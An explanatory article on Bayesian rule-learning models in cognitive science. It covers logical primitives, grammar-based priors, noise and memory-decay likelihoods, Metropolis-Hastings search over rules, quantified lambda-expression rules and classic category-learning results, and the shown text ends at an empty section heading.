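# Bayesian inference over logical primitives as a model of how people learn rules

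## Learning a rule from examples, and why the choice of primitives matters

People can often work out a hidden rule from a handful of labelled examples. One family of models in cognitive science describes this as Bayesian inference. In these models, the learner considers many possible rules, each a combination of a few logical operations such as "and", "not" and "there exists", and revises how probable each rule is as the examples come in. Psychologists fit these models to people's answers partly to predict what people will learn and where they will make mistakes. The more ambitious aim is to find out which logical operations people have available.

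In a typical experiment, a participant sees a red triangle and a blue square on a screen and guesses which of them are "wudsy", a word the experimenters invented. The participant then learns that the triangle is wudsy and the square isn't. Next comes a red circle, and after guessing again, the participant learns that it is wudsy too. By now the participant probably suspects that "wudsy" means "red", but the examples so far also fit "red or a triangle". Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, gave people a task of this kind with rules that ranged from "blue" to "exactly one other element is the same colour".

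Being red, being square and being small are features, which an object has or lacks regardless of the objects around it. Boolean connectives, such as "and", "or" (which allows both) and "not", combine statements into longer ones whose truth depends only on the truth of the parts. A rule that needs only features and connectives, such as "blue or small, but not both", is a Boolean rule. Other rules depend on the rest of the set. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, give the example "same shape as a yellow object". A red circle satisfies this rule only if the set contains a yellow circle, so no combination of the red circle's own features can settle whether it does. A rule like this is called quantified because it needs a quantifier, either "there exists", which is true if at least one object fits a description, or "for all", which is true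 if every object does.

The primitives of a rule-learning model are the basic operations it can use without building them from others, and its library is the set of logical primitives it has. A grammar is a library plus rules for combining its primitives. If the grammar lets "or" join any two statements, it can generate "red or square", then "(red or square) or small", and so on without end, so even a very small library can produce an unlimited number of rules. A Bayesian rule model performs Bayesian inference over the expressions that a grammar can generate. Many papers call such a model a "probabilistic language of thought", though *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, 2015) uses the term more broadly, for any system of concepts that combine like words and carry probabilistic knowledge.

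### A language for thinking

The name comes from the language of thought hypothesis, which says that people think in a mental code whose symbols combine by rules, as words do in sentences. The meaning of a complex thought then depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged, which is why "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" are different thoughts with the same parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* credits William of Ockham with the first systematic treatment of the idea, around 1323. In 1854 George Boole, after whom the Boolean connectives are named, tried to write the laws of thought as an algebra. The modern debate dates from Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975), which argued that the best psychological theories of the day already assumed a mental language. One of Fodor's examples was concept learning.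 He argued that if people learn a concept by testing hypotheses about it, they must have a language in which to state those hypotheses.

This argument leaves the contents of the language almost entirely open. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) point out in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* that most early accounts did not specify which symbols were likely to be basic and which the mind builds from others. Rule-learning experiments try to answer that question for one small part of thought, and they do not require all thought to work the same way. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) count logical operators among six typical features of a language of thought, but allow that the mind may also hold images, maps and other formats. Piantadosi and colleagues likewise grant that much human thinking isn't rule-like.

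### Weighing one rule against another

Bayes' rule prescribes how a reasoner should revise beliefs in the light of data. Each hypothesis h, here a candidate rule, has a prior probability P(h), the reasoner's degree of belief in it before any data arrive. The likelihood P(d | h) is the probability of the data d if h were true. The posterior P(h | d) is the degree of belief in h once the data are in:

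P(h | d) = ( P(d | h) × P(h) ) / ( Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′) )

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration and makes the posteriors add up to one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that because the prior and likelihood are multiplied, a very small value for either makes the posterior small unless the other is large enough to compensate.

Take the three objects above: the red triangle (wudsy), the blue square (not wudsy) and the red circle (wudsy). Suppose the learner considers just five rules. "Red" and "triangle" start at 0.3 each, "blue" at 0.2, and "red and triangle" and "red or triangle" at 0.1 each. If labels never contain mistakes, the likelihood is 1 for a rule that gets all three objects right and 0 for any other. Only "red" and "red or triangle" survive. The examples favour neither, so the posteriors keep the ratio of the priors, three to one: 0.75 for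 "red" and 0.25 for the longer rule. (Real models derive the prior from the grammar and let labels be noisy.)

To predict the label of a new object y, the learner need not settle on one rule. It can average the predictions of all the rules, weighting each by its posterior:

P(y is wudsy | d) = Σ P(y is wudsy | h) × P(h | d)

A blue triangle fails "red" and passes "red or triangle", so the model gives it a 25% chance of being wudsy.

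Tenenbaum (1999), in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, used this averaging to explain how eight people behaved in a number game. They saw numbers that a hidden computer program accepted and rated how likely it was to accept others. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ratings for those that seemed close to 16 in some way, such as 8 or 17. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. On Tenenbaum's account, many hypotheses remain plausible after one example, so averaging over them produces ratings that vary gradually. After the four examples, a single hypothesis has almost all the weight, so the ratings are high for numbers that fit it and low for nearly all others.

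Graded answers can also come from an exemplar model, the established rival of the Bayesian rule model. An exemplar model has no rule and classifies a new item by its similarity to remembered examples. The blue triangle matches a wudsy object in shape and a non-wudsy object in colour, so an exemplar model also gives an in-between answer. Since both models can produce uncertain answers, a single one isn't enough to decide between them. Researchers compare the models over large numbers of answers, usually with one or both of the following measures.

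To compute a held-out log-likelihood, the researchers fit a model to part of the data, then add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to people's answers in the rest. These logarithms are never positive, so a total closer to zero means a better model.

R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's predictions account for, and a perfect score is 1. In the number game, Tenenbaum's full model scored 0.91, compared with 0.47 for a version that used only the most specific hypothesis consistent with the examples.

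### The same concepts at different lengths

People have the concept "tallest", which no library of primitives can express without quantifiers, so the library must contain more than "and", "or" and "not". But expressive power doesn't settle most of the choice, because many libraries can express exactly the same concepts, though they differ in how long the expressions are.

Exclusive or, or xor, is true when exactly one of two statements is true. With "and", "or" and "not" in the library, "red xor square" becomes

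(red and not square) or (not red and square)

which takes five connectives. A tighter version, "(red or square) and not (red and square)", still takes four. Put xor into the library as a primitive, and one connective does the job, so that the rule is exactly as long as "red or square".

A library can also shrink. NAND, short for "not and", is true unless both of its inputs are true, and it suffices by itself for every Boolean rule. Since nand(A, A) just means "not A", the statement "A or B" becomes

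nand(nand(A, A), nand(B, B))

or in words, "A and B are not both false". An everyday rule now needs three operations where it used to need one. The table counts the connectives in the shortest expression of five rules under each library.

| Rule | and, or, not | and, or, not, xor | NAND only |
|---|---|---|---|
| not red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red and square | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| red or square | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| not both red and square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
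| red xor square | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If shorter rules are easier to learn, a learner whose only primitive is NAND should learn "not both red and square" sooner than "red or square", while a learner whose primitives are "and", "or" and "not" should learn "red or square" sooner.

The choice of library also changes the model's predictions about individual objects, even when the examples are the same. Suppose a learner has seen that a red circle and a blue square are wudsy and that a blue circle isn't. "Red or square" and "red xor square" both fit, and they differ only on red squares. For simplicity, assume that these are the only two candidates and that each extra connective halves a rule's prior. Without xor as a primitive, "red or square" is three connectives shorter and so eight times as probable, and the model gives the next red square an 89% chance of being wudsy. With xor as a primitive, the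 two rules are equally probable, and the chance drops to 50%.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (a different Goodman from the co-author of the wudsy study) gave reason to think that whether one rule is simpler than another depends on the language used to state them. He invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules give different predictions for the first emerald examined after t. "Grue" looks more contrived than "green" only in a language that starts from "green" and "blue", where its definition has to mention a date. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a language could instead start from "grue"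 and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green), and its speakers would need the date to define "green".

The same is true of logical connectives. If a learner's primitives were "and" and "xor", "or" would seem contrived, because it would be defined as (A xor B) xor (A and B). Chomsky (2021), who studied with Goodman, makes a similar point about theories of language. He says that simplicity, once defined explicitly, is relative to the formal system in use.

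Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, partly avoids the dependence on the choice of primitives. As Piantadosi and colleagues note, it depends on the choice of programming language only up to an additive constant. That constant matters little for long objects, but for rules of one to five connectives it can easily be larger than the differences in complexity between rules.

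Goodman appealed to practice in his own solution, arguing that people project "green" into the future because it has a much longer record in past predictions than "grue" has. Psychologists can also appeal to what people do. If simplicity depends on the language, then the rules people find simple are evidence about the language they think in. Piantadosi and colleagues use this idea to test for primitives experimentally. For example, if people learn "red or square" more easily than "red xor square", that is evidence against xor as a primitive, whereas finding the two equally easy is evidence for it.

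The inference assumes that people favour rules that are short in their own mental code. The survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) covers models in which learning consists only of searching for the shortest rule that fits the examples. A Bayesian rule model instead builds the preference for short rules into the prior, so enough contrary examples can overcome it.

How hard a rule is to learn can depend on how many objects it is true of, as well as on its length. "Circle and blue" is true of fewer objects than "circle or blue", so each positive example of it gives the learner more information, and a learner with no bias between the two might still learn the "and" rule first. A ranking of rules by difficulty is therefore weak evidence about primitives on its own. The stronger method is to give the model one library at a time, run it on the same examples that people saw, and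 check which library best predicts their answers, including their mistakes.

Even if one library of primitives clearly fit the data best, that would not show that its primitives are innate. The participants are adults, who may have built xor out of other operations years ago and used it as a single unit ever since. Carcassi and Szymanik (2023), in *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, used simulations to test whether learning data can identify a learner's Boolean library. They found that an experimenter could in principle recover the vast majority of libraries, but that success depends crucially on the design of the experiment.

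## How the model builds, scores and searches for rules

A Bayesian rule model needs a set of candidate rules and a prior probability for each. The set is infinite, so most models generate both the rules and their priors from a probabilistic context-free grammar. The grammar builds a rule by repeatedly replacing placeholders, called nonterminals, with something more specific. Each permitted replacement is called an expansion. The grammar is context-free because a nonterminal has the same expansions whatever symbols surround it, and probabilistic because each expansion has a probability, with the probabilities for each nonterminal adding up to one.

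A toy grammar needs only two nonterminals. BOOL stands for any statement that is true or false of an object. It expands to FEATURE with probability 1/2, to "BOOL and BOOL" with probability 1/4 and to "BOOL or BOOL" with probability 1/4. FEATURE expands to circle, triangle, square, blue, green or yellow, each with probability 1/6. The rule "circle or blue" then takes five steps:

| Expression so far | Probability of the step |
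|---|---|
| BOOL | (start) |
| BOOL or BOOL | 1/4 |
| FEATURE or BOOL | 1/2 |
| circle or BOOL | 1/6 |
| circle or FEATURE | 1/2 |
| circle or blue | 1/6 |

The grammars of Piantadosi and colleagues work the same way but have more layers. In their standard Boolean grammar, BOOL can also expand to "not BOOL", and picking a feature takes two steps, first choosing colour, shape or size and then choosing one of that dimension's three values. Most of the expansions only look up features, and just three express logic. In *Learning and the language of thought*, an earlier version of the same work, Piantadosi (2011) reports that the grammars matched people's learning better with two trivial rules added, one true of every object and one true of none.

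### Why short rules get a higher prior

The simplest prior for a rule is the product of the probabilities of all the expansions that built it:

P(h) = θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θₖ

where θ₁ to θₖ are the probabilities of the k steps. For "circle or blue" this gives 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/576. The rule "circle" takes only two steps and has a prior of 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The same kind of prior works for things other than logical rules. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) uses it for programs that assemble figures of imaginary aliens out of parts.

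In the toy grammar, each extra connective also adds a feature, and together they multiply a rule's prior by 1/48. The prior therefore falls exponentially with length, although the grammar contains no explicit penalty for long rules. Part of the fall occurs because there are more long rules to divide the probability among. The six single features share a total probability of 1/2, while the 72 expressions with one connective share 1/8.

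(The probabilities can't be entirely arbitrary. Each "and" or "or" creates two new BOOLs, so if the connectives together had a probability above 1/2, some derivations would go on for ever.)

A grammar generates expressions, and several expressions can mean the same thing. "Circle or blue" and "blue or circle" each have a prior of 1/576, so together they give their shared meaning a prior of 1/288. Longer paraphrases such as "circle or (blue or blue)" add a little to that prior.

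### Why reusing a feature dimension costs less

The fractions in the toy grammar were made up for the example, and a different choice would change the model's preferences. If "or" had a much lower probability than "and", for instance, the model would penalise a rule more for containing alternatives than for containing joint conditions. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008), avoided choosing. They treated the expansion probabilities as unknown, gave every possible setting of them equal weight, and averaged the prior over all the settings. Piantadosi and colleagues used a more general version, in which some settings can weigh more than others:

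P(h) = Π_A B(C_A + D_A) / B(D_A)

The product runs over the nonterminals A. C_A is a list of counts, one for each expansion of A, of how many times the rule h uses that expansion. D_A is a list of positive numbers, again one for each expansion, which are parameters of the model. B is the multinomial beta function,

B(c₁, …, cₙ) = Γ(c₁) × … × Γ(cₙ) / Γ(c₁ + … + cₙ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which for a whole number n equals (n − 1) × (n − 2) × … × 1. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a Dirichlet-multinomial.

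The formula is easier to understand as a procedure that builds a rule step by step. At each step, the probability of an expansion is its D plus the number of times the rule has already used it, divided by the total of these sums for all expansions of the same nonterminal. Each use of an expansion therefore makes it more likely to be used again.

Suppose that a feature starts with a choice between colour, shape and size, that each of these has three values, and that every D is 1. The first feature of a rule is a colour with probability 1/3. The second is again a colour with probability (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 1/2, and a shape with probability 1/4. Reuse also favours repeating the same value, so if the first colour is blue, the probability that a second colour is green falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Overall, the features in "blue or green" contribute 1/72 to the prior and those in "blue or circle" contribute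 1/108. The first rule therefore starts out 1.5 times as probable as the second, whereas with fixed, equal probabilities the two would be equally probable.

Larger D values weaken the preference for reuse. With every D at 100, one earlier use raises the probability of a second colour only from 100/300 to 101/301. The ratios between the D values set how probable each expansion is at the outset. The same parameters therefore capture both how readily people use a primitive and how strongly they tend to reuse it. The model includes a preference for reuse because people seem to attend selectively to one dimension, and find "circle or square" easier than "circle or red".

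### Rational Rules

The model of Goodman and colleagues has the name Rational Rules. It is the special case in which every D is 1 and all rules are in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and"s. The authors compare this format to a dictionary entry, with a number of alternative senses, each of which lists the conditions an object must meet. Their grammar, with its symbols renamed for readability, has these expansions:

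- ENTRY → (SENSE) or ENTRY; ENTRY → false
- SENSE → CONDITION and SENSE; SENSE → true
- CONDITION → FEATURE₁, FEATURE₂, … or FEATUREₙ
- FEATUREᵢ → "feature i has value 1"; FEATUREᵢ → "feature i has value 0"

The words "true" and "false" serve only to end a list, since adding "and true" or "or false" to a statement does not change whether it is true. A starting symbol places the finished statement inside a claim about every object x: x has the label if and only if the statement is true of x.

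With four features, the rule "feature 1 is 0" uses each expansion of ENTRY once and each expansion of SENSE once. Each of these nonterminals contributes B(2, 2)/B(1, 1) = 1/6 to the prior. The choice of feature contributes 1/4 and the choice of value 1/2, so the prior is 1/288, or about 0.0035. (The paper prints 0.0017, but its own factors multiply to 1/288.)

A longer rule, "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0", has a prior of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. Replacing feature 2 with a second mention of feature 1 keeps the rule the same length but raises its prior by a factor of 2.7, to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Length has a much larger effect, and Goodman and colleagues describe it as the dominant influence on the prior.

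### Scoring a rule when labels can be wrong

If a rule had to get every example right, a single misremembered label could eliminate the correct one. Rational Rules therefore assumes that any example may be an outlier, which the learner should ignore, with probability e^(−b). The likelihood of the labels is then proportional to

e^(−b × Q)

where Q is the number of examples that the rule gets wrong. To see where this comes from, consider the examples one at a time. If the rule gets an example wrong, the example must be an outlier, which contributes a factor of e^(−b). If the rule gets it right, the example may or may not be an outlier, and the two probabilities add up to 1.

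The parameter b controls how much accuracy counts relative to simplicity. Goodman and colleagues illustrate this with nine objects from a 1978 experiment by Medin and Schaffer. "Feature 1 is 0" classifies seven of the nine correctly, and a longer rule about features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 4 classifies all nine. The longer rule's prior probability is 58,800 times lower, so it becomes the more probable of the two only when two mistakes reduce a rule's probability by more than that factor, which happens once b exceeds about 5.5. In their simulations with b = 1, "feature 1 is 0" and "feature 3 is 0" have the highest posterior probability, at 0.234 each. With b = 6, the longer rule has the highest, at 0.059, compared with 0.027 for each of those two, and the rest of the probability is spread over many other rules.

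Repeating the examples has the same effect as raising b. Six passes through the same examples with b = 1 are mathematically the same as one pass with b = 6. As training continues, the model becomes less likely to treat an awkward example as an outlier and more likely to choose a complex rule.

Piantadosi and colleagues used a similar likelihood with two parameters. With probability α, the label follows the rule. Otherwise it comes from a random source that produces "yes" with probability β and "no" with probability 1 − β. (Their main text calls α the amount of noise, but in the formula a higher α means less noise.) A label can agree with the rule either because it followed the rule or by luck, which gives four cases:

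| | Label is "yes" | Label is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule gives "yes" | α + (1 − α)β | (1 − α)(1 − β) |
| Rule gives "no" | (1 − α)β | α + (1 − α)(1 − β) |

When β is 0.5, the two likelihoods are equivalent, because each mistake divides a rule's score by (1 + α)/(1 − α), which corresponds to e^b. The 2016 version also allows stray labels to be "yes" more often than "no", or the reverse.

Both likelihoods give the probability of the labels, taking the objects as given. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, contrast this with the number game, where the hidden program picks the examples from the concept. In that game, a hypothesis that admits k numbers gives each a probability of 1/k, so every example that fits both a narrow and a broad hypothesis favors the narrow one. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, "multiples of ten"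 (10 numbers up to 100) has a likelihood 5⁴ = 625 times that of "even numbers" (50 numbers). In the wudsy experiment, Piantadosi and colleagues generated the sets at random so that participants would have no reason to think anyone had chosen the objects to be informative, and a narrow rule gets no such advantage.

### A worked example

In the toy grammar, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, a "yes" label has probability 0.95 under a rule that gives "yes" and 0.05 under a rule that gives "no", so each mistake divides a rule's score by 19. The table compares four rules when a blue circle, a green circle and a blue triangle are all labelled "yes". The scores for the two longer rules include both word orders. The last column adds another green circle and another blue triangle, also labelled "yes".

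| Rule | Prior | Likelihood of three labels | Posterior after three | Posterior after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle | 1/12 | 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| blue | 1/12 | 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| circle and blue | 1/288 | 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.002 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| circle or blue | 1/288 | 0.95³ = 0.857 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

After three examples, "circle or blue" is the only one of the four rules without a mistake, but it is still less probable than "circle" or "blue". Its prior is 24 times lower than theirs, and one mistake lowers their likelihood by only a factor of 19. After five examples they have two mistakes each, which lowers their likelihood by a factor of 361, and "circle or blue" is much more probable than either. If labels could never be wrong, it would have had all the probability after three examples.

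Considering only four candidates is a simplification. "Circle or triangle" and "blue or green" also fit all five examples, and in this grammar they have the same prior probability as "circle or blue". A prior that favours reuse would give them a higher probability, since each uses only one dimension. An object that is neither a circle nor blue, such as a green triangle, would help to distinguish the three rules.

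### Recent examples and the strength of the prior

In the likelihood so far, the order of the examples makes no difference. Piantadosi and colleagues added a memory decay, which gives older examples less weight:

log P(labels | h) = Σᵢ (n − i + 1)^(−γ) × log P(labelᵢ | h)

Here n is the number of examples so far and i is each example's position, so the latest example always has a weight of 1. When γ is 0, all examples count equally. When γ is 1, the example before the latest counts half as much, and the tenth most recent counts a tenth as much. The decay follows a power law, so it is steep at first and then flattens out. In the wudsy experiment, the decay is counted in whole sets of objects, and the model allows separate values of γ for positive and negative examples.

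The paper defines γ as positive and puts a minus sign in front of it, as above, but then reports negative values, such as −0.1 for one of its simulations. In the printed formula, a negative γ would give older examples more weight than newer ones. But the paper explains a value near −1 as giving an example ten back a tenth of the weight, so the reported numbers must be the exponent itself, with the minus sign already included. Piantadosi has the same inconsistency in the earlier version.

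Decay can change which rule has the highest posterior. In the worked example, if γ = 1 and the three objects arrive in the order blue circle, green circle, blue triangle, the rule "circle" misclassifies the latest object, so its likelihood is divided by the full factor of 19. "Blue" misclassifies the object before that, so its likelihood is divided by only √19, or about 4.4. The posterior of "blue" rises to 0.71, while "circle" falls to 0.16 and "circle or blue" to 0.13.

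Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that a purely Bayesian learner would not discount evidence in this way. They included the parameter so that the model could describe people with imperfect memory. But in their experiment the earlier sets stayed on the screen with the correct answers, so the parameter may measure how much people attend to old examples as well as how well they remember them.

The model also raises the prior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature parameter that adjusts how strongly the prior counts. In the toy grammar, "circle" is 48 times as probable as "circle or blue" (counting only that word order), and a temperature of 2 would reduce this ratio to about 7. As T grows, the prior gets closer to weighting all rules equally, and as T approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the shortest rules.

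### From rules to answers

The model predicts a new object's label by averaging the predictions of all the rules, weighting each rule by its posterior probability. This average is called the posterior predictive. In the worked example without decay, a yellow circle fits the rules "circle" and "circle or blue", which together hold 64% of the posterior after three examples. Allowing for noise, the model predicts "yes" with probability 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.64, or about 0.63. After five examples, the probability is about 0.90.

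There are two ways to relate such a probability to people's answers. In probability matching, each person keeps track of the whole posterior and says "yes" 63% of the time. In hypothesis sampling, each person has just one rule, or a few, drawn at random from the posterior. About 64% of people have rules that give "yes", and with the same noise added, 63% of all answers are "yes". Both accounts therefore predict the same average for a large group. Goodman and colleagues prefer hypothesis sampling because it requires less memory and because individuals' answers in several older experiments seem to come from a few definite rules. Rational Rules also includes a small probability that a person gives the answer they believe is wrong, to account for inattention and slips of the hand.

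### Searching an infinite space

The posterior predictive is a sum over every rule the grammar can generate, so it cannot be computed exactly by adding up the terms. In a small enough domain, it can be approximated by sampling rules and grouping those that classify every object the same way. Lake and colleagues did this when they re-implemented Rational Rules for objects with three two-valued features, which allow only eight objects and 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them into members and non-members. They drew a million rules from the prior, merged those that produced the same division, and used the frequency of each division as its prior probability. This would not work for the wudsy experiment, where 27 kinds of object form more than 100,000 different sets of one to five, and a quantified rule can give the same object different labels in different sets.

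The usual solution is a Metropolis-Hastings search, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is too large to write out. Goodman and colleagues adapted it to grammars. The search has one current rule at any time, stored as a tree that records which expansions built it, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick one of the nonterminals in the tree at random and delete everything below it.
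2. Regrow that part by following the grammar, choosing expansions at random. The result is the proposed rule.
3. Move to the proposed rule with a certain probability, and otherwise stay with the current one.

From "circle or blue", for example, the search might delete "blue" and regrow it as "green and triangle". Because it sometimes picks the topmost nonterminal and regrows the whole rule, it can reach any rule from any other. The probability of moving from h to h′ is the smaller of 1 and

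[P(d | h′) / P(d | h)] × [P(h′) / P(h)] × [N(h) / N(h′)] × [R(h) / R(h′)]

The first ratio compares how well the two rules fit the data d, and the second compares their prior probabilities. The other two correct for the procedure proposing some rules more readily than others. N(h) is the number of nonterminals in the tree of h, and R(h) is the probability of growing h from scratch with the expansion probabilities used in step 2. If those probabilities are the same as in the prior, the second and fourth ratios cancel.

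In the worked example after three labels, suppose the current rule is "circle" and the proposal is "circle or blue". The likelihood ratio is 19. The tree for "circle" has two nonterminals (one BOOL and one FEATURE) and the tree for "circle or blue" has five, so the product is 19 × 2/5 = 7.6 and the search always moves to the proposal. In the opposite direction, the product is 1/7.6, so the search moves about 13% of the time. Without occasional moves to worse rules, the search would get stuck on the first decent rule that had no better neighbour.

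In the long run, the search spends time on each rule in proportion to the rule's posterior probability. It is practical because it needs only the ratio of two rules' posterior probabilities, not a sum over all rules. Goodman and colleagues ran the search for 30,000 steps at a time and averaged five runs for most results. *Flexible Compositional Learning of Structured Visual Concepts* (2021) used the same kind of search to find programs that describe pictures, with three runs of 100,000 steps for each problem.

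Piantadosi and colleagues had a harder task because they also had to find the parameters that best fit people's answers. Each new setting of the parameters changes the posterior of every rule, and repeating the search for each setting would have taken far too long. Instead, they first ran the search for 100,000 steps at every point in every sequence of examples for each concept, and saved the 100 best rules found at each point. They pooled these rules and used them in place of the infinite space of rules. Because the first search had used one particular prior, they also drew 10,000 rules from the current prior at regular intervals during fitting and added the best 25 to the pool.

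In the simulations, at most ten or so rules held nearly all of the posterior probability at any given moment, so the shortcut of leaving out the rest should change the predictions very little. A rule that the search never found can't contribute, though, and the search is most likely to miss long rules with quantifiers. Repeated fits gave replicable results, which is reassuring, but the researchers could not repeat them often because one run on the Boolean concepts alone took about 50 days of processor time.

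### Which parts describe the learner

Piantadosi and colleagues used Bayesian inference twice. The learner in the model infers a rule from labelled examples, and the scientists infer the learner's parameters from people's answers. In the second inference, the data are the counts rᵢ(x) of how many participants gave the set of labels x to the i-th set of objects. The score of a parameter setting is

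log P(answers) = Σᵢ Σₓ rᵢ(x) × log P(x | earlier labelled sets)

plus the logarithm of a prior on the parameters, which has little influence when there are so many answers. The probability inside the sum is the posterior predictive. The same sum, computed for sequences of examples that played no part in the fitting, is the held-out log-likelihood that the authors used to compare libraries. This second inference is a statistical tool, and it would be just as legitimate if people turned out not to be Bayesian at all.

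The psychological claims are in the first inference. The library and grammar are a hypothesis about which operations people have and how they combine them. For example, disjunctive normal form makes sense as a psychological hypothesis only if people think of concepts as lists of alternatives. The prior describes which rules people find natural, and the likelihood and decay describe how they weigh evidence. The temperature is harder to classify, because it sets the strength of a psychological preference but was introduced as part of the data analysis.

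Regrowing trees and keeping a pool of saved rules are only ways to carry out the model's calculations. The model is intended as an account at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves and not the steps it takes to solve it. It describes the average of many people and does not specify whether any one of them has a single rule in mind or several. Goodman and colleagues, in their 2015 chapter on the probabilistic language of thought, place their own hypothesis a little lower. It is meant to go beyond a mapping from inputs to outputs and describe the mind's concepts and the inferences they license, but it also leaves out the process that carries out those inferences. Separate experiments study how individuals search for a rule.

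### Adding quantifiers with lambda expressions

The rules so far look at one object at a time. "Larger than every other object" also has to refer to the other objects, and for this the grammar needs a way to name them. Piantadosi and colleagues used lambda calculus, a notation for functions that the logician Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s. The expression

λx. (circle(x) or blue(x))

is a function that takes an object x and returns true if x is a circle or blue. The part before the dot names the input, and the part after it gives the computation. For rules about sets, the function has a second input, S, the set on the screen.

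The quantifiers "forall" and "exists" are also functions, and each takes a test and the set of objects to apply it to. The set can be S or others(S), which is S without x. In the more limited of the two basic grammars with quantifiers, the test has to be a single feature, as in exists(blue, others(S)), which means "there is another object that is blue". That grammar can't express "there is another object that is blue and has the same shape as x", because the test would have to compare two objects.

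The fuller grammar allows a test to be a new lambda expression with its own variable. It also has relations between objects, such as "larger" and "same shape". TEST, SET and OBJECT are now nonterminals too, and the rule "unique largest" grows like this:

| Expression so far | What the step does |
|---|---|
| forall(TEST, SET) | BOOL becomes a quantifier |
| forall(λy. BOOL, SET) | the test becomes a new function of y |
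| forall(λy. larger(OBJECT, OBJECT), SET) | the function compares two objects |
| forall(λy. larger(x, y), SET) | two steps fill in the objects |
| forall(λy. larger(x, y), others(S)) | the quantifier covers all objects but x |

The finished rule takes x and S as inputs and is written λx S. forall(λy. larger(x, y), others(S)), meaning "for all other objects y, x is larger than y". In a set with one large, one medium and one small object, it is true only of the large one. If two objects tie for largest, it is true of neither. Changing "larger" to "at least as large" gives a different concept, "one of the largest", which is true of both. Replacing others(S) with S would make the rule false of every object, because no object is larger than itself. If the set contains only one object, the rule is true of it by default, because there are no others to compare it with.

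OBJECT can expand to a new variable y only inside the function that introduced y, so the available expansions depend on context and the grammar is no longer strictly context-free. Piantadosi and colleagues add the expansion whenever a derivation creates a variable, and give all the variables available at that point equal probability. The rest of the model, including the product of probabilities and the search, works as before.

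The prior favours shorter rules, whether or not they contain quantifiers, so a longer quantified rule needs more evidence. In a simulation with the target "there exists a smaller blue object", the model first settled on "size 3", the largest size, then on "there exists a smaller object", and only then on the correct rule. When the target was "exactly one other element is the same colour", the model still ranked "there exists another object of the same colour" above the correct rule after all 25 sets. In a library that has only "exists" and "forall", "exactly one" takes two quantifiers, one to state that such an object exists and one to rule out a second. A library with "exactly one" as a primitive would need only one quantifier, so a learner with that library should need less evidence to find the rule.

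## Evidence from which concepts are hard to learn

If people prefer short rules, concepts that need long rules should be harder to learn. Psychologists tested versions of this idea decades before anyone built a Bayesian rule model. They taught people many concepts, ranked the concepts by how many mistakes people made, and looked for a property that would explain the ranking. In 1962 Neisser and Weene proposed the length of a concept's shortest Boolean description. But this did not explain the ranking that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had published in *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), as Goodwin and Johnson-Laird point out in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013).

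### Six types of category

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used eight objects that varied in three features with two values each, such as color (black or white), shape (square or triangular) and size (large or small). In every problem, four objects belonged to category A and the other four to category B. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but many differ only in which features they use for the same rule structure. Sorting by color, for example, is the same type of problem as sorting by size. Grouping equivalent problems together leaves six types.

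| Type | An example of category A |
|---|---|
| I | white objects |
| II | black squares and white triangles |
| III | small white objects and large triangles |
| IV | objects with at least two of the features white, triangular and small |
| V | white objects except the large square, plus the large black square |
| VI | objects with none or exactly two of the features black, square and large |

Type II is a biconditional, because an object is in category A if and only if "black" and "square" are both true of it or both false. Category B is then "black xor square". In types III, IV and V, the rule for category A is close to "white", with one exception in each category. In these examples, the large white square is always in category B, and one black object is in category A. That black object is the large triangle in type III, the small triangle in type IV and the large square in type V. In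 type VI, changing any one feature of an object moves it to the other category, so stating the rule comes close to listing the members.

In the first experiment, participants saw the objects one at a time, guessed the category of each and gradually learned the right answers. In two later experiments they saw all the objects at once, already sorted, and had to remember the categories and formulate a rule. Some participants classified geometrical shapes and others everyday objects. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird say the results were highly consistent despite these differences. Type I was the easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI.

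Type II was surprisingly easier to learn than types III to V. It should be harder if people simply extend what they have learned about one object to similar objects. For example, the large black square is in category A, but two of the three objects that differ from it in just one feature are in category B. Every other object in a type II problem also has two of its three closest neighbors in the opposite category. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people overcome this by attending selectively, since they can ignore size in type II but need all three features in types III to V.

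### Counting feature mentions

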